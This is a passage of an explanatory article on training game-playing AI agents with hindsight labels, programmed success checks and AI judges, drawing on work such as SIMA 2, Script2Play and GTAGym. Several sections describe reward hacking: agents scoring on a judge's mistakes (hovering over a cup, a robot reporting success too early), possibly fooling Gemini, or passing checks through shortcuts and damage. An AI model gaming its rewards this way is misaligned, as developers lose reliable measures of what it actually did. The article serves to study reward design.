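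An AI judge saves little where labeling already took people little time. It would have saved Jelley and colleagues less than an hour of human work, and they would still have needed the day of play. It could save far more in DeepMind's simulated house, but five-minute episodes full of free-form requests are probably harder to judge than laps of a racetrack.

VLMs can also write hindsight labels, so cheap AI labor doesn't clearly favor either method. A VLM isn't always cheaper than a person. In Schmid and Frosio's Trackmania tests, Qwen3.5 used 1,456 tokens (small units of text or image data) per question. They asked three questions about each short sequence, which takes about 6 million tokens for 5,500 frames. A person labeled the same frames in less than an hour. At $20 an hour, the VLM is cheaper only if it costs less than about $3.30 per million tokens. It also missed most of the barrier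 hits. Asking all three questions at once used fewer tokens but generally made the answers worse. Combining this approach with the correction fitted to human answers gave the best balance of quality and cost.

### One more instruction, one more preference

Once an agent has learned from relabeled play, a new instruction often costs nothing. The agent can carry out a typed instruction if the recordings contain the skill and MineCLIP encodes the words correctly. If text doesn't work, the user might be able to give the instruction as a video clip instead. To find such clips, Lifshitz and colleagues wrote a tool that searches a tenth of their recordings for the closest matches to a sentence, and then they chose a clear example by hand.

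Relabeling costs much more when the agent lacks the skill being taught, because people have to record new demonstrations. OpenAI spent about $8,000 on 420 hours of recordings of contractors building houses in Minecraft. After training on them, its VPT agent made 213 times as many crafting tables as before and began to make wooden and stone tools. OpenAI used ordinary behavioral cloning, but relabeling would need the same kind of recordings.

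Each new preference takes more time or data. Preference Goal Tuning takes up to an hour of play per round and, if a person does the judging, about as long to watch the attempts. The developer can then store the tuned goal and reuse it for that task. In Bleeding Edge, a preference for a different jump pad requires another day of practice. DeepMind collected 121,000 episodes to improve tower building alone.

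Some preferences should apply to every task, such as leaving other players' houses alone. Tuned goals don't suit these preferences because each goal covers one task, so 1,000 instructions could take 1,000 hours of play. With relabeling, someone would have to go through the recordings again, add the preference to the labels and retrain the policy. A reward model costs more at first but can apply the same judgment to many instructions. DeepMind used 5.1 million marks to train one reward model for whatever people asked for in the simulated house. The agent's score under that model rose about as much on held-out episodes as on those it practiced on, so at least some of the improvement carried over to new requests.

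## Can automatic success checks do what human preferences do?

DeepMind needed 5.1 million human marks to train the reward model for its simulated house. For many game tasks, a short program can check for success instead, for example by detecting a new log in the player's inventory. Researchers call a reward from such a program a *verifiable reward*.

Let $V_l(\tau)$ be a check that returns 1 if the trajectory $\tau$ fulfills the instruction $l$, and 0 if it doesn't. Hindsight relabeling starts with a trajectory and looks for an instruction it passes. Reinforcement learning starts with the instruction and adjusts the policy until more of its own attempts pass:

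$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(s_0,\,l)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0,\,l)}\big[V_l(\tau)\big],$$

where $s_0$ is the game state in which the attempt begins. Failed attempts lower this average, so lucky successes mislead the agent much less than they do in imitation. At the ravine, jumping earns 0.5 on average and the bridge earns 0.9, so training favors the bridge.

### Practice with checks in SIMA 2

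After SIMA 2's supervised training on annotated play, Bolton and colleagues had it practice tasks, each with a starting state, an instruction and a success check. Most of the tasks came from contractors, who started in random game states, explored, and suggested several things a player could do from there.

The team found more tasks by running its checks over all its recordings of human play. Wherever a check showed that a player had completed a goal, the team paired that goal with a nearby game state. It then dropped any task that people couldn't finish within the time limit.

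This second source is a kind of hindsight relabeling, since a program finds an instruction that the play happened to fulfill. But the agent receives only the starting state and the instruction, and has to find its own way to the goal. The recording mainly serves to show that the task is possible. In the case of the player who crept after a deer and then picked raspberries, an agent that imitates the recording learns to creep, while one that practices "pick raspberries" from the same spot gains nothing by creeping, because it only uses up time.

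The checks worked much like those used to test the first SIMA, though in commercial games they could also use pixel colors and the agent's key presses and mouse movements. The agent also earned rewards for correctly answering questions about what it saw.

Bolton and colleagues don't report how much this stage improved SIMA 2's play, but they do report its effect on the model's other abilities. The losses from supervised training grew to 8.4% in coding and 19.5% in science, but shrank to 15.4% in mathematics. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) reports a gain in play for a different agent, whose success rate on a set of Minecraft tasks rose from 65.1% to 80.7% when its earlier training was followed by reinforcement learning with feedback from the game.

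SIMA 2's lead over the first SIMA was about as large on tasks judged by people as on tasks checked by programs. That is encouraging, because the agents trained on scripted rewards in DeepMind's simulated house did poorly when people gave the instructions. SIMA 2 practiced a wider range of tasks and started from a model that already understood language well. Either difference could explain why it did better with people.

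### Gemini as task setter and judge

Writing checks for a new game takes manual work, so Bolton and colleagues also tried using Gemini to judge success. They used ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, which SIMA 2 had never trained on. One Gemini model proposes a task that the agent can probably do in its current situation. After SIMA 2 attempts the task, another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

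To measure the improvement, the team first used a fixed set of tasks, including "Gather the berries" and "Extinguish the campfire". At the start, SIMA 2 succeeded on less than a quarter of them. After several rounds it passed all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game.

However, Gemini supplied both the rewards and these scores, so the scores would also have risen if the agent had learned to fool Gemini. A second experiment is more convincing because it measured progress in the game, which is hard to make by fooling a judge. The team trained the agent on tasks that Gemini chose, then had a person guide it through the early stages of the game. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

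The same loop also worked in explorable worlds generated by the Genie 3 model. With Gemini again as the judge, SIMA 2 practiced in urban scenes and improved on nearly all of its training tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also scored higher on most tasks in natural scenes, where it hadn't practiced.

Google DeepMind (2025) describes this as learning in new games "without additional human-generated data". That is true of the gameplay, but human judgment still shaped the reward. Besides their side-by-side comparisons, Bolton and colleagues collected yes-or-no ratings of whether attempts had succeeded. They adjusted Gemini's scoring instructions until the scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of attempts. Under these instructions, the agent also loses points for unnecessary actions, so the score measures more than completion.

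So the loop is close to RLHF. People's comparisons still determine what counts as good behavior, but they shape a written prompt instead of a reward model's weights. This should take far fewer comparisons, because Gemini can already recognize berries and campfires.

### What happens when the judge is wrong

Mistakes by a judge can do more harm in reinforcement learning than in imitation. An agent that imitates wrongly labeled play reproduces the errors roughly as often as they occur, while one that practices for reward looks for whatever scores best, including behavior the judge scores wrongly. If real attempts to pick up a cup succeed 40% of the time, but the judge mistakes a hand held just above the cup for success 60% of the time, training will teach the agent to hover its hand over the cup.

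In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot trained on a VLM's rewards collected more and more of them without ever completing the task, because the VLM often reported success too early. *SOLE-R1* (2026) finds that general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini fail as judges mainly in this way. A model trained to judge robots usually recognized failure, but its scores were sometimes too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from.

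A person would easily catch some of the mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) tested a Gemini model designed for robotics. The model gave 2 points out of 5 to a robot that had pulled a drawer open as asked, and 5 to one that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where the toy belonged.

Programs make fewer mistakes of this kind, but they break more easily. *VeriCUA* (2026), a paper on computer-using agents, describes rule-based rewards as precise but brittle and hard to scale. A model that watches passively is more flexible, but it can verify only what the screen shows. The paper proposes a judge that actively looks for evidence and learns what to check and when to stop. With this judge's rewards, the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in four attempts rose by 3.2 percentage points. In a game, such a judge could open the inventory to check whether the axe is there.

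### Writing the check before the game

Liu and colleagues avoid much of this problem by generating the game as well. Their system, Script2Play, gives a coding agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 a specification of a skill, such as jumping over gaps. The agent writes a small game in Roblox, a platform for user-made games, along with the instructions, the success check, and an expert controller that plays the game. Because the agent wrote the game, the check can read the game's exact state instead of interpreting an image.

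The expert can read the state too, but it acts through the keyboard and mouse. Its successful attempts form the training set,

$$\mathcal{D} = \{\tau : V_l(\tau) = 1\},$$

and a model learns from them by behavioral cloning. The instruction comes before the action, as in setter-solver data, and there is no reinforcement learning.

In one game, the player crosses a bridge with gaps and lasers and has to stop at the requested marker, either red or blue. An attempt fails if the player falls, touches a laser, goes past the marker or takes longer than 14 seconds. The player also has to stand still at the end, which hindsight labels don't teach. Of 990 recorded attempts, 988 passed.

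Each scene comes with two instructions that require different actions, so the model can't tell from the picture alone which marker the expert will choose. Using the instruction lowers the loss for that decision by up to $\log 2$, or 0.69, so training strongly pushes the model to use it.

Liu and colleagues screen the games before using them. The expert must succeed in at least 95% of tests. Success must be rare for players that stand idle, walk straight ahead or press random keys, and for an expert that pursues the other instruction's target. This last test catches success checks that ignore the instruction. The coding agent can repair some faults in up to three rounds of changes. People still wrote the specifications and spot-checked each game's code and a short video.

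The 95% requirement also limits how much the filter can favor lucky actions. Keeping only successful attempts can make an action at most $1/0.95$, or about 1.05, times as common as it was in the expert's play. A remaining problem is that the expert may use information the trained model can't see. It can walk straight to an enemy behind a wall, while the model gets only the current frame. In two maps of the shooter Doom, the model had to explore to find enemies, health and ammunition. In the harder map it scored 4.08, compared with 10.04 for Game-TARS. The instruction was only to kill enemies, so the model also had to infer that it needed supplies.

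### Relabeled human play against checked demonstrations

The closest thing to a direct test against hindsight labels comes from Liu and colleagues, who used clips of Minecraft play recorded by OpenAI's contractors. Each clip was labeled with a task event it contains, such as mining a certain block. They trained one model on 8.7 hours of these clips and another on 8.7 hours of scripted demonstrations, with the same starting weights, training tasks, instructions and number of training steps. They trained a third model on all 40.4 hours of human clips available for those tasks.

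| Training data | Success on familiar tasks | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8.7 hours of labeled human play | 45.6% | 40.4% |
| 40.4 hours of labeled human play | 52.7% | 40.6% |
| 8.7 hours of scripted demonstrations | 67.1% | 53.3% |

(For the two smaller datasets, each figure is the best result from five stages of training.)

Models trained on scripted demonstrations did better than those trained on human play at every stage, by 9.7 to 18.3 percentage points on new tasks. More than four times as much human play hardly improved success on new tasks. The gap was wider with only about two hours of data each, when the scripted model succeeded on 41.8% of familiar tasks and the human-play model on 14.3%. But the model trained on 40.4 hours of human play was better at using menus, succeeding on 45.9% of new menu tasks, compared with at most 35.1% for the scripted model.

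Wrong labels probably don't explain the gap, since the events had really happened. But the experiment changes more than the timing of the instruction. The scripted expert has the exact location of everything and plays consistently, which makes it easier to imitate than a contractor. Its recordings also run from the start of the task to the finish. The human clips last 4.8 seconds around the event, so they probably cut off much of the approach and include some actions after the task was done. A fairer test would have people carry out the same instructions and would keep only the attempts that pass the check.

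In another comparison, all three models were built on Qwen2.5-VL, an older model with 7 billion parameters. The version trained on 26.9 hours of scripted Minecraft play succeeded on 45.9% of tasks in the OpenHA benchmark. A version trained on roughly 145 hours of human play succeeded on 31.5%, and HiSTEVE, which combines supervision derived from human play with reinforcement learning, succeeded on 37.4%. The training procedures and amounts of data also differed. In games made with another engine, the scripted-play and human-play versions both scored close to zero.

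### Where agents stand now

OpenHA tests whether agents can follow Minecraft instructions that involve acting in the world, using menus and fighting. Liu and colleagues compiled these success rates:

| Agent | Gameplay used in training | World | Menus | Combat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | About 70,000 hours | 6.0% | 0.8% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| STEVE-1 | About 70,750 hours | 8.0% | 3.2% | 3.9% | 5.0% |
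| Game-TARS MoE-mini | About 22,000 hours | 72.0% | 55.4% | 66.1% | 64.5% |
| Script2Play | 150 hours | 63.9% | 66.4% | 78.6% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not listed | 72.9% | 80.6% | 53.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Not listed | 68.7% | 84.9% | 69.4% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not listed | 80.7% | 96.0% | 71.4% | 82.7% |

STEVE-1 is far behind, but the table doesn't show how much of that is due to hindsight relabeling, because the systems also differ in base model, size and training method. Script2Play started from Qwen3.5-4B, a recent model already trained on images and language, while STEVE-1 got its knowledge of language from MineCLIP. The base model seems to matter a great deal. Trained on 8.7 hours of scripted play, Qwen3.5-4B scored 53.3% on tasks it had never practiced, while the older 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 26.9 hours, scored 45.9% on the full benchmark.

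The last three rows are general-purpose commercial models, tested at low reasoning effort. Two of them beat every specialized agent in the table. In 2025, Bolton and colleagues tested Gemini models that had no gameplay training, and these could barely act in SIMA 2's worlds. General models have improved quickly since then, even allowing for the different tests.

### Rebuilding a commercial game to check it

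Commercial games usually hide the information needed for a precise check. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *GTAGym* by rebuilding parts of Grand Theft Auto V, an open-world crime game, in their own 3D environment. They used walkthrough videos to split 75 of the game's story missions into short tasks by hand. *GTAGym* has 103 tasks in the rebuilt world and 47 aiming tasks that use images from the original game.

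Because Chen and colleagues control the environment, their checks can be very specific. For example, to stop a fleeing car, the agent has to hit it from the front. The agent must also stay ahead of the car and within 2.5 meters of it while the car's speed stays at or below 3 meters per second for 1.5 seconds, so a car that merely slows down for a corner doesn't count.

They then trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, by reinforcement learning on 50 new tasks that involved walking to a destination. The reward for an attempt was

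$$R = S + 0.3\,(1-S)\,P - 0.1\cdot \mathbf{1}[N > 100],$$

where $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $P$ is the fraction of the initial distance to the goal that the agent had closed by the end, and $N$ is the number of rounds of interaction. A success earns 1, or 0.9 if it took more than 100 rounds. A failure that gets halfway earns 0.15. Distance rewards had failed in Andrychowicz and colleagues' robot experiments, but here distance only separates better failures from worse ones.

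Success on walking tasks that the model hadn't practiced rose from 54.2% to 72.9%. Some of the improvement carried over to other skills, with success rising from 46.7% to 73.3% for climbing and from 57.6% to 69.7% for tasks in water. Driving stayed at 3.3%, flying and stopping vehicles stayed at zero, and shooting fell from 73.6% to 68.1%.

Chen and colleagues also tested the model on 100 tasks in the real Grand Theft Auto V. It succeeded at 23, up from 15 before training, though the gain could partly be luck. People had to judge these attempts from video because the automatic checks work only in the rebuilt world.

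The game normally pauses while a model decides what to do. When Chen and colleagues let the game keep running, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate in the 3D tasks fell from 62.1% to 39.8%, and it failed every task that involved following, stopping or escaping from someone. A general model's high score in a paused game may therefore not carry over to one that runs in real time.

### Passing the check and playing well

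A check covers only what its author can detect and thinks to include. In GTAGym, the check for a drive requires the agent to arrive in a vehicle but allows any physically possible shortcut, so an agent that cuts across the pavement passes just like one that stays on the road. OpenHA also reports only whether the agent completed the task, according to *KPHarness* (2026), which describes a system for improving agents on that benchmark. An agent that gathers wood by tearing down a neighbor's hut could get the same result as one that chops down a tree.

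Programs can check some aspects of how an agent completes a task. GTAGym penalizes slow play, and Script2Play's checks can fail an attempt for a forbidden event even if the agent reaches its target. With access to the game's state, a developer could fail any attempt that damages the hut, whatever the instruction was. That would be easier than adding "without damaging the hut" to thousands of labels. But the developer has to anticipate each kind of damage, because the checks won't penalize any that aren't listed.

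It is still hard to program a check for qualities such as tidiness, and Bolton and colleagues relied on people for tasks without a workable check. A model with a scoring guide can assess more than a programmed check can, as Gemini did when it deducted points for unnecessary actions, but its scores had to be checked against human preferences.

Checks also stop being informative once the agent succeeds reliably. With GRPO, which Chen and colleagues also used, an agent learns nothing from ten attempts to build a house if they all pass a yes-or-no check or all fail it. A person can still prefer one finished house to another.
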